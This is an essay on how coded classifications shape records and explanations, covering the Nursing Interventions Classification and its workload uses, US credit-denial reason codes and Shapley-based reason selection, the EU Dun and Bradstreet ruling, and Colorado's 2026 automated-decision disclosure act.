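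The team compromised by standardising only down to the level of the intervention. Hospitals had to adopt the labels and definitions unchanged, but could modestly adapt the activities listed under each intervention. This also helped avoid offending experienced nurses, who found it insulting to read that they should shake down a thermometer after use.

The team also deliberately left some work out. The first edition omitted leech therapy, despite enough research to support it, because critics might have seized on its medieval associations. The second edition included it, once the list had gained some standing. Both editions omitted administrative care, partly because the team thought it more urgent to establish nursing as a hands-on clinical discipline.

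### What a manager can do with a coded task

Once a task has a code, a manager can assign it a time and multiply that by a wage to get a cost. Any task that doesn't require a registered nurse then looks cheaper if an assistant does it. NIC supplies both the time and the minimum training. Rodríguez-Suárez, Rodríguez-Álvaro and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Nursing Interventions Classification and Nurses’ Workloads*, write that hospitals can use the average times to set rates of pay. Bowker and colleagues warn that hospitals might use such a list to reassign the "unskilled" parts of nursing.

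The manager's reasoning is weak because it assumes that the portions of the nurse's work can be separated. Suppose a registered nurse costs $48 an hour and an assistant $24. A 20-minute walk with the hip patient costs $16 with the nurse and $8 with the assistant, so the hospital seems to save $8. But the nurse may also have used the walk to check the patient's pain and reassure her. If the nurse now needs ten separate minutes for that, they cost $8 and cancel the saving. If nobody does it, the patient misses that care, but the accounts still show the $8 saving.

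Supporters of coding can use the same example. The reassurance disappeared from the calculation because it had no code, and a hospital looking for savings will find it easiest to cut work that isn't in its records. Bowker and colleagues similarly argue that work missing from information systems is at a huge disadvantage, because nobody can evaluate or reward it. They quote a colleague's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", even if the numbers are doubtful. Where insurers pay by disease code, the hospital already has a number for the broken hip but may not have one for the reassurance.

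### Evidence from later use

Both arguments depend on hospitals using the codes. The University of Iowa College of Nursing reports that hundreds of health care agencies have adopted NIC, and lists translations into more than a dozen languages. These figures show interest in NIC but don't measure how much care nurses code with it. Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues searched for research on NIC and workload up to the end of 2021 and found only eight relevant studies, mostly from Brazil. They concluded that the evidence was weak and noted that NIC is not widely used in clinical practice. *Electronic Nursing Records* (2024) cites a Canadian assessment that nursing care remains largely invisible in most electronic records, despite decades of work on nursing vocabularies.

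Good evidence shows that people measure how long coded tasks take. *Assessing time use in long-term institutional care*, for instance, presents an instrument for observing care-home staff that uses NIC codes for tasks such as bathing and feeding. But the times printed in NIC are rough estimates. In one American orthopaedic unit, only 11 of more than 40 interventions took about as long as listed.

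Another study reviewed by Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues followed 200 patient transfers, for which NIC allows 16 to 30 minutes. Nurses took 9 to 12 minutes on average and nursing assistants took 7 to 11, so a manager going by time alone would send an assistant. But 46% of the staff left out parts of the handover of clinical information and paperwork, and staff neglected the patient's care needs in up to 39% of cases. Some of the speed may therefore have come from skipping work that the code was supposed to include.

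The eight studies identified, counted or timed interventions, so they do not show whether hospitals went on to give coded work to lower-paid staff. The Norwegian ward is a small counterexample. Its staff did turn the care plan into a management tool, much as critics would have predicted, but they used it to show how much attention each patient needed. A project leader reminded one nurse to enter that a patient required one-to-one care, which, if anything, supports a request for more staff.

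The evidence is also mixed for the claim that uncoded work is cut first. In one study in the review, registering prescriptions had no NIC code but made up about a third of the indirect care (work done away from the patient) that observers recorded by remote observation. It presumably survived because the ward could not run without it. Planning a task does not protect it either. *Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process* (2025) reports that nurses who are short of time often leave non-urgent planned interventions undone, although planning them has already added to the workload. Comfort and conversation are probably among the easiest things to postpone, whether or not they have a code. None of these studies compares budget cuts to coded and uncoded work in similar hospitals, which would be a proper test.

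The burden of recording is easier to show. *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* (2021) cites a finding that hospital nurses make about 640 entries in electronic charts during a 12-hour shift, or nearly one a minute. It also cites a survey in which 78% of respondents found electronic documentation slow and difficult, and 68% thought it contributed little to patient care. NIC does not account for most of this burden, because these charts hold many other kinds of data. The nurses interviewed for *Voices From the Frontline* (2026) described charting as exhausting, but the study also cites evidence that electronic records can save about 1.4 minutes per patient.

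The Norwegian case comes closer to isolating the burden of the list itself. Staff liked the overview it gave them, especially a night nurse who covered four wards and could see each patient's main problems at a glance. But they spent a lot of time searching for codes and clicking through menus. They then had to explain the codes, many of which, one nurse complained, "say absolutely nothing" by themselves.

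The project's nurses had hoped that a good plan would nearly eliminate the daily written report. Ellingsen and colleagues found that this was largely an illusion. Nurses read the report aloud at the change of shift but not the plan, so they sometimes wrote the same thing in both. The ward's psychologist relied on the nurses' narrative notes, and physiotherapists had sometimes added to the old paper notes, whereas the coded plan was for nurses alone. The plan made nursing more visible to nurses but did little for their colleagues. It didn't serve patients any better either, and a head nurse from another department observed that patients had no language suited to such schemes. In May 2005 the hospital's head nurses decided not to proceed with the codes for the time being.

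### Three principles for designers

Bowker and Star end their book with three principles drawn from their case histories. The principles are general, but a designer can turn each into a procedure.

Under the principle of balancing, designers should leave some terms open, as boundary objects that each group can define for its own work. A designer could check for each field whether readers need to compare entries between sites. If they do, the field needs one fixed definition. Otherwise, each site can write its own, and the manual should state that the variation is deliberate, or a later editor may standardize the definitions. NIC follows this pattern, with fixed labels and adaptable activities.

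Keeping voices retrievable means letting later users find out who shaped a category and who objected. Once software has built a list into its menus, people tend to take it for granted, and outsiders lose their chance to influence it. The remedy is to keep a dated file for every code, recording its proposer, the evidence, the objections and the rejected alternatives, and to give the public a way to request changes. NIC does part of this, since its book explains how to propose a change and credits the people whose changes are accepted. But readers of the first edition could not have known that leeches were left out for fear of ridicule. Such a file would also preserve objections to the whole project, like William Cody's 1995 complaint that NIC was excluding earlier nursing theorists and adopting the language of a single school.

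To attend to exclusions, designers need to check what ends up under "other" and who decided that it should. In the Norwegian software, the vendor had arranged the codes under 12 headings, and the last, "other things", included tasks delegated by doctors. A designer can count how often each group of users picks the residual category, read a sample of those cases and add codes where a pattern appears. This will miss cases that users record under a standard code that doesn't fit. One nurse on the ward explained that when she could not find the right intervention, she had to take the closest one. Designers therefore also need to read the free text that people attach to standard codes. In one patient's plan, the nurses had added their own words to six of the eleven diagnoses.

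## Standard reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders choose from a standard list of reasons when they refuse credit. Unlike the nurse on the Norwegian ward who took the closest code when she could not find the right one, they are not allowed to give a reason that only roughly fits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required them since 1976 to give reasons for "adverse action", the legal term for refusing an application or, in certain cases, worsening the terms of existing credit.

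The statute, in the text govinfo publishes, gives a lender thirty days after receiving a complete application to announce its decision, and entitles any applicant it turns down to a statement of reasons. A later clause, which OpenJurist reproduces, requires that statement to contain the specific reasons. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, supplies the details and requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage under which a lender cannot simply refer to its internal standards or report that the applicant's score was too low.

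CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance that the agency has since withdrawn, describes two purposes of the notices: to prevent and expose discrimination, and to educate applicants so that they can improve their credit or get a lender's mistakes corrected. According to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues cite, lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. The requirement works mainly against direct discrimination, and only if the stated reason is the real one, since a lender that refused a woman because of her sex could write "length of employment" instead.

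An accurate reason may still not help the applicant understand the refusal. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if its scoring system relied on it, even if the applicant cannot see how the age of her car relates to repaying a loan.

### The sample form

CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices that lenders may copy or adapt. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 reasons, plus a line for "other". In shortened form, and sorted here by subject, the reasons are:

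| Subject | Reasons on the form |
|---|---|
| Application | Incomplete |
| Credit references | Too few; unacceptable type; impossible to verify |
| Employment | Impossible to verify; length; temporary or irregular |
| Income | Impossible to verify; too low for the amount; too many obligations in relation to it |
| Residence | Impossible to verify; length; temporary |
| Credit history | No file; limited experience; poor record with this lender; overdue debts to others; collection or court judgment; garnishment (deductions from wages to repay a debt); foreclosure or repossession; bankruptcy; number of recent inquiries (checks of the credit report) |
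| Collateral | Insufficient value or type |

If a bank refuses a woman a loan for a van because it is not satisfied with two months of invoices, it would tick "unable to verify income" on the form. The form lists this separately from income that is too low, a distinction that would be lost if both were called "income". Lenders can tick several reasons, and ticking one to four of the 23 gives 10,902 possible combinations, so the list can express far more than its length suggests. But the ticks cannot show how much each reason counted.

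The form's 23 reasons won't cover every factor a lender might use. Under Appendix C, a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, if a bank counts references from other banks but ignores those from finance companies, it must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the box for credit references in general. Lenders can add reasons to the form, or tick "other" and explain. The explanation gives the applicant detail that an "other" category usually omits, but not in a form that analysts can count.

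The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notices, closes other loopholes. If an applicant passes the automated scoring and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons given must come from the officer's review. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must include that fact. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.

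### From a score to a notice

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant and compare the total with a pass mark. This makes it fairly easy to see where an applicant lost points. In a machine-learned model, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so someone has to decide how to divide the score among the facts.

Suppose such a model puts the van buyer's probability of default at 20%, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Credit modellers often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Her log-odds are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 and the cut-off is ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, so she is 0.81 above the cut-off. The sample notices for consumers have no field for this gap. An applicant who narrowly missed the cut-off gets the same notice as one who missed it by a wide margin, provided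 the same factors rank highest for both.

To explain the refusal, the bank needs to compare her with other applicants. For scorecards, the commentary accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants or of those at or slightly above the pass mark. The bank then looks for the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. In this invented example, more points are better.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
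|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Debts in relation to income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 15 points behind on employment and 10 on debts, so her main reason for refusal is a short time in work. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points behind on employment and 25 on debts, so the main reason becomes too much debt. The commentary accepts both methods.

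*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulation with a machine-learned model. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency (overdue payments) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Delinquency contributed most to the gap when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. With the same model and applicant record, revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

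The choice of reference also arises in a procedure for writing notices that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The company later filed a patent application for it. Nair and colleagues discuss several possible references, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues, who analyse the procedure, argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. Compared with a very strong profile, she might seem to fail on points where many successful applicants also fall short. She is unlikely to find out which reference the bank used, since the sample letter for scored applications mentions only a comparison with "other applicants".

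The bank also groups the model's inputs into factors that it can name. Sudjianto and Burakov keep the balance, the credit limit and utilization together, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Changing one without the others would produce a record that no applicant could have. However, the applicant can't tell from a grouped factor which input counted against her. If she owes $4,000 and the credit bureau has recorded her $10,000 limit as $5,000, her utilization looks like 80% instead of 40%. A notice that refers to "revolving credit" gives her little reason to check the limit.

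The ranking also depends on how factors are grouped. If eight measures of payment history each independently add 0.5 to the log-odds, they rank first when combined into a single factor that adds 4. If they are ranked separately, the notice may omit all of them.

Next, the bank starts from the reference record and switches one factor at a time to the applicant's values, noting how much the log-odds rise. The rise can depend on the order of the switches, so the bank averages over every possible order. The result is the factor's Shapley contribution:

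φ(g) = average over all orders of [ s(S ∪ {g}) − s(S) ]

Here g is the factor, S is the set of factors that already have her values when g's turn comes, and s is the model's log-odds for that mixture of the two records. Four factors can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The contributions always add up to the difference between her score and the reference, so the bank can account for all of it. But a single number for each factor doesn't show whether the factor affected the score on its own or only in combination with another.

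The bank then keeps the factors with the largest contributions. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but its commentary states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. These two provisions are hard to reconcile when many factors each contribute a little to the difference. If 20 factors contributed equally, four reasons would cover a fifth of the difference, and the choice of which four to give the applicant would be arbitrary.

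Finally, the bank turns each factor into a phrase. It need not explain how or why the factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough and "too short a period of residence" is optional. Most people could guess that the period was too short, but the direction isn't always so easy to guess with a machine-learned model. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the age of a credit file could count for or against an applicant, depending on how much credit she was using. The phrase "length of credit history" alone would not show whether a longer history had helped or hurt her.

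Phrases can also be too broad. According to the CFPB's 2023 circular, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, a lender that writes "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rules, even if it treated the profession as a sign of future earnings. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or the goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

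### Factors that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong when a bank ranks factors by Shapley contribution. A short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only if she has both. Delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5 above the reference.

In half of the orders, the bank switches credit history before utilization. The log-odds don't change when it switches the history, and they rise by the full 4 when it then switches utilization. In the other half, it switches utilization first and the log-odds rise only when it switches the history, so each factor gets an average of 2.

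| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either unlisted factor would help more than correcting either listed one. Suppose the applicant's score must fall by 3.5 for her to qualify, and the credit bureau has misreported her utilization. Correcting that entry would get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it. If she corrects only the delinquency or only the inquiries, the bank will refuse her again.

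The numbers are much larger than one would expect in practice, since adding 4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 55. The example still works because dividing all the numbers by ten would not change the ranking.

Ranking factors by how much each correction would achieve on its own can fail, as a case from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose that, for the earlier applicant with missed payments and a debt in collection, either problem is enough to trigger a single penalty of 4. Correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking gives both factors zero, and the notice may omit the largest problem in her file. Shapley contributions would again be 2 each, so they don't show whether correcting one factor would remove the entire penalty or none of it.

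Even in the original example, ranking by single corrections would put credit history and utilization on the notice, but an applicant who corrected both would come down by only 4. Correcting delinquency and inquiries would bring her down by 5.5. The best pair to correct is delinquency and either of the interacting factors, which would bring her down by 7, but neither ranking selects that pair. Which notice is more useful depends on whether she can correct one factor or two, and the bank usually won't know.

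Shanklin and colleagues find legal support for a reference near the cut-off, but not for any particular way of dividing joint effects. Shapley contributions avoid counting the same 4 points twice, which is a reasonable aim if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. If it means the deficiencies most worth correcting, a bank has to show why ranking factors by Shapley contribution is still appropriate. Since Appendix C lets lenders add reasons, a bank could in principle write "limited credit experience combined with high use of available credit". This would record the interaction but make the list of reasons longer.

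### Assumptions behind a short list of reasons

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made a broader criticism in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons* (2020). Both kinds of explanation highlight a few of a model's inputs and withhold the rest, which suits lenders because they can use a model of any complexity and keep it secret. But Barocas and colleagues argue that the highlighted inputs help an applicant only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

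They point out, for instance, that a change in an input may not correspond to anything a person can do. The van buyer can lengthen her employment only by waiting, and taking a better-paid job to raise her income would reset it to zero. Statistics about past applicants also don't show which changes are easy. A rise of $5,000 in income and a fall of $5,000 in debt may be equally common in the bank's data, but one may be far harder for her. A change can also affect her life outside the application. Giving up freelance work for a salaried job might get her the loan but leave her unable to look after her children in the afternoon.

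The remaining assumptions are about the model. An explanation is a poor guide to an applicant's next application if the bank has since retrained the model, or if improving one input beyond a certain point can lower her chances. It is also incomplete if the bank's answer is more than a yes or no, since the bank could approve her at an interest rate she can't afford.

Barocas and colleagues think attempts to fix these problems create others. To pick reasons an applicant can act on, the bank would have to learn more about her life and judge what is feasible for her, though the notice is supposed to respect her autonomy. Giving her more useful detail would also reveal more of the model. And the bank gains unchecked power because it decides what to highlight.

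Most of this applies to the educational purpose. A regulator looking for discrimination needs the real grounds for a refusal, whether or not anyone could change them, and an applicant can dispute a false entry without planning to change their own behavior. The bank's freedom to choose is a problem for both purposes, because the bank can try several defensible reference applicants, groupings and ranking methods and see which reasons they produce before settling on one. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research on how this kind of ambiguity can let providers select explanations that are difficult to contest.

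### What an applicant can check

An applicant who suspects an error needs to see the record behind the reason, and her rights depend on where the bank got it. If it came from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, the wording in Appendix C states that she can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any mistakes. If it came from another outside source, she can ask in writing about the nature of the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes this difference for rental histories, where two people with the same late rent could receive the same phrase but have quite different ways to check it.

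An applicant who is refused credit may get two lists of reasons. If the bank used a credit score from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a list of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if inquiries are among them. These factors explain the agency's score, not the bank's decision, and the bank can't substitute them for its principal reasons. Form C-1 puts both lists in the same notice, and they can contain similar phrases. The agency can't clear up any confusion about the bank's reasons, because it took no part in the decision.

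Accuracy and comprehensibility need separate tests. Shanklin and colleagues compare notices with the model, and Sudjianto and Burakov use simulated and actual credit records, so neither study can show what a reader would learn from a notice. The commentary cites no evidence for its view that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A suitable test would give people a notice and ask which entry they would check or what they would change before applying again.

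Discrimination is even harder to detect from a single notice. "Length of residence" looks neutral, but PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. Finding such a pattern requires comparing many refusals and knowing who received them.

### The law after the changes of 2025 and 2026

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among them both circulars on notices for algorithmic decisions. Circular 2022-03 had confirmed that lenders must give applicants reasons however complex their models are, and Circular 2023-03 contained the examples about professions and purchases. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center adds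 that the agency's announcement did not question any document's content.

Lenders must still give specific reasons because the statute requires it, and Appendix C still bars them from simply ticking the closest listed factor. The circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own, but lenders and applicants have lost current official examples of how specific a reason has to be. An applicant's lawyer can still argue that "purchasing history" is too vague, but can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current view.

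It is doubtful whether the CFPB has issued a replacement. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article for mortgage lenders, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 5, 2026. The CFPB's *Recent updates* does not list it, although that log may not include circulars, and the article's description closely resembles the withdrawn circular of 2022. Lenders should not rely on the reported circular without finding the original.

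In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but left the notice requirements alone (CFPB, 2026). The change on disparate impact still affects what people can do with the notices. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect even if the lender had not intended one. If thousands of notices now showed that length of residence excluded one ethnic group far more often than others, that pattern alone would not breach the regulation, although intentional discrimination remains illegal.

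According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have challenged them in court, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027.

A separate CFPB rule of May 1, 2026 removed denial reasons from the data lenders must report on small-business credit. A business can still obtain the reasons for its own refusal, but officials won't be able to use the reported data to count how often lenders give each reason.

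## Laws that require plain language instead of codes: the Dun and Bradstreet ruling and Colorado's act

An American lender can explain a credit denial by ticking "length of employment" on a form and adding nothing. Some newer laws require an explanation written for the person who receives the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union required one in its 2025 Dun and Bradstreet ruling, which arose from a dispute over an Austrian phone contract. A Colorado act requires plain-language descriptions of many automated decisions, from hiring to insurance claims, starting January 1, 2027.

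### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit check by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 legal blog analysis of the case, CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

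The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit agency argued that trade secrecy protected it from telling a woman more about how it had assessed her. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the purpose is to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

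The Court ruled that an agency can't comply just by sending the customer a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough, even if accurate. It suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

An invented scoring rule shows the difference. A customer starts with 600 points, gains 2 for each month at her current address, loses 40 for each unpaid bill, and needs 640 to pass. Someone with 14 months and no unpaid bills scores 628, so the agency could tell her that she would have passed with 20 months. If she has actually lived there for 26 months, she now knows which record to contest. She could also work out the 20-month threshold from this formula, but not from a real model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

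The formula still contains more information than the sentence about 20 months. A specialist could use the formula, but not the sentence, to calculate that each unpaid bill cancels out 20 months at an address. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the Court accepted a loss of Shannon information in return for information that the customer can use.

The agency also has to choose which change to mention. Suppose the customer has 14 months at her address and one unpaid bill, so she scores 588. She would have passed with 40 months at her address, or with 20 months and no unpaid bill. An explanation that gives only the first option is true, but it leaves out the bill, which she could pay tomorrow. The ruling settles what kind of explanation is too technical, but the assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identified behind counterfactual explanations apply here too, so a simpler explanation won't necessarily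 help.

### Who sees the trade secret

If an agency believes that an adequate explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which balances the rights and interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The authority or court then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a general exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The privacy blog datenschutz-notizen identifies the Austrian provision as Section 4(6) of the country's data protection act.

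Different readers can therefore receive different accounts of the same decision. The agency's engineers have the whole model, a judge may see the protected parts, and the customer gets a short explanation. She can't test that explanation against the model, but the judge could have an expert do so. However, if an agency sends her a clear explanation that misdescribes the model and never mentions a trade secret, she may see no reason to complain, and then nobody compares the explanation with the model.

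Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the affected person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

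An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical use before then.

### What Colorado requires

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). It replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services if an automated system "materially influences" them, meaning that the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

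A refusal counts as an adverse outcome, and so can much worse terms, such as a higher price that puts the service out of reach. Within thirty days of such a decision, the organisation must send the person three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
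- an explanation of her rights, which include correcting wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, having a human reconsider the decision.

The last right lets her correct her recorded income, but not a score or prediction itself.

California's new rules, which take effect on the same day, cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement, while Colorado's act also covers systems that guide or assist a human (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A Colorado employer therefore has to describe how a person and a program divided the work, which can be difficult if the program's recommendation matched the person's decision.

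The act leaves much of the detail to the state's attorney general. The Department of Law published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them on October 6. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department had adopted rules by December 2. The adopted rules expressly cover debt collection and the servicing of existing loans, and they set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

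The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* contains sample disclosures, though their wording may change in the adopted rules. The act requires a description of the decision and the system's role, and the draft would also require the "principal reasons" for the outcome. A bare reference to internal standards would not be enough, much as under Regulation B for American lenders.

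The draft goes further by requiring an organisation to identify any inference about the person that it relied on, along with the data behind it. The organisation must also disclose any score it relied on and any fact that led to automatic refusal. An organisation that can't accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply, even if its model is complex. But requiring accuracy does not settle which of the conflicting measures of faithfulness an auditor should use.

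### A sample disclosure next to a ticked box

In one of the draft's examples, a landlord uses an automated system to set security deposits. Tenants have paid deposits of $1,500 to $2,500 for apartments of the same size, and the system sets one applicant's at $2,500. The sample disclosure states that an automated system was the sole basis for the decision, gives the amount, and adds that "your application did not provide sufficient rental history".

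Suppose the landlord had ticked a box marked "insufficient rental history" instead.

| What the tenant might want to know | Ticked box | Sample disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What was the reason? | Too little rental history | Too little rental history |
| Did a person take part? | Not stated | No |
| How much is the deposit? | Not stated | $2,500 |
| How much history would have been enough? | Not stated | Not stated |
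| How much less could she have paid? | Not stated | Not stated |

The sample is better only because of the facts surrounding the reason, which a form could supply with one field for the amount and another for the system's role. The reason itself is no more informative as a sentence than as a code, so she still doesn't know whether to look for one more landlord reference or wait two years.

Another sample disclosure is more useful. An organisation that helps people with the costs of buying a home turns down an applicant because her income is above the programme's $75,000 limit. The disclosure states the limit and that exceeding it means automatic refusal, so if she earns $71,000, she can see that something is wrong. However, a codebook could also print the limit next to the code, because it is the same for everyone. Neither would include the income that the organisation had on record for her.

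The scholarship sample is written in plain, grammatical language, but it is less specific than a good code would be. A school's system awards a student half of her tuition, and the disclosure lists the principal reasons as her income, the financial information in her bank statements and her high school grades. It does not state whether her income was too high or impossible to verify. Form C-1 has separate entries for the equivalent reasons for refusing credit.

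The legal case for free text is stronger when nobody drafting a list could have anticipated the reason. In another example, a private school rejects an applicant partly because its system inferred her future academic performance from social media. Under the draft, the school would have to give that reason in writing. On a fixed list, it would probably be recorded as "other", and neither the family nor a regulator would learn much from that.

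Free text is also useful for incomplete applications. An employer that rejects a candidate for this reason must name what is missing, such as five years of employment history and current professional licences. A single code for "application incomplete" would not give her that detail. Once she knows what is missing, she can supply it, though the employer need not consider the new documents unless she asks for human review.

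### Ticked boxes will survive in lending

Colorado's act will change little about the reasons given for a loan refusal. It accepts a federal credit notice that also meets the state's requirements, so lenders don't have to send two. Under the August draft, a lender that sends a proper federal notice has to add only instructions for obtaining more information and an explanation of the applicant's rights. A Denver bank that refuses someone a van loan could still send a form with "unable to verify income" ticked, now with a link to the name of the system and the sources of its data.

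The link may help her more than a rewritten reason, because if the bank got its figure for her income from a data broker, she needs to know which broker.

AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told the Department of Law that pairing the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure was the least burdensome option. Lenders would still have to draft the disclosure, build it into their systems and train staff, and AFSA asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules. This extra work supports the case for a standard form, but it has no bearing on whether the form should give reasons as codes or sentences.

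The draft gives Bank A's customers more information when no federal notice applies. In its debt collection example, the bank refers an overdue credit card account to collections. The sample disclosure attributes this to inferences about the customer's likelihood of repaying, and lists where she lives, her credit score and her payment history as the data behind them. A customer could reasonably object to the bank's use of where she lives, which a box marked "repayment risk" would not have revealed.

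### Categories of data and grounds for a challenge

An organisation could follow the rules and still send a letter that doesn't help. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, criticised the October draft for this in a comment summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A rejected job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can argue that the record is wrong, that the employer misapplied its requirement, or that the conclusion doesn't follow.

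Thornhill's distinction also shows a weakness in the August draft, under which "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, and so is even "health condition information". The second phrase identifies a kind of data but not what counted against the person. An insurer could send it to someone with asthma and to someone whose file wrongly lists diabetes. Both letters would be in plain language, but the wording wouldn't help the second person find the mistake.

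Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. A hiring program might rank an applicant low because she has little experience, and a manager might reject her because only the top ten get interviews. She would need both facts to decide whether to dispute her record or the cut-off. The samples mostly give one combined list of reasons.

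Businesses object to more detailed disclosure because of cost and secrecy. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) opposes a requirement to name each source of personal data, including the sources data brokers used. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wants them to disclose only categories such as "public records". Crenshaw also argues that the act, which asks for the "types, categories, and sources" of data, would not need to mention categories if companies had to name every source.

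That argument is weak, because a tenant can know the category of data, such as criminal history, without knowing its source, such as a particular court. To correct a false conviction, the tenant has to know which court or broker to write to. The objection about brokers' own suppliers is stronger, since a landlord may have no way to find out where a broker bought its records.

Crenshaw also fears that people could use disclosed scores to reconstruct a company's model. One score would reveal very little about a model with hundreds of inputs, but the risk is more serious if a fraudster can submit many applications, change one detail each time and collect the scores. Zweifel-Keegan writes that California will nevertheless give people access to the specific output of the systems it covers. Evidence on this risk may therefore be available soon.

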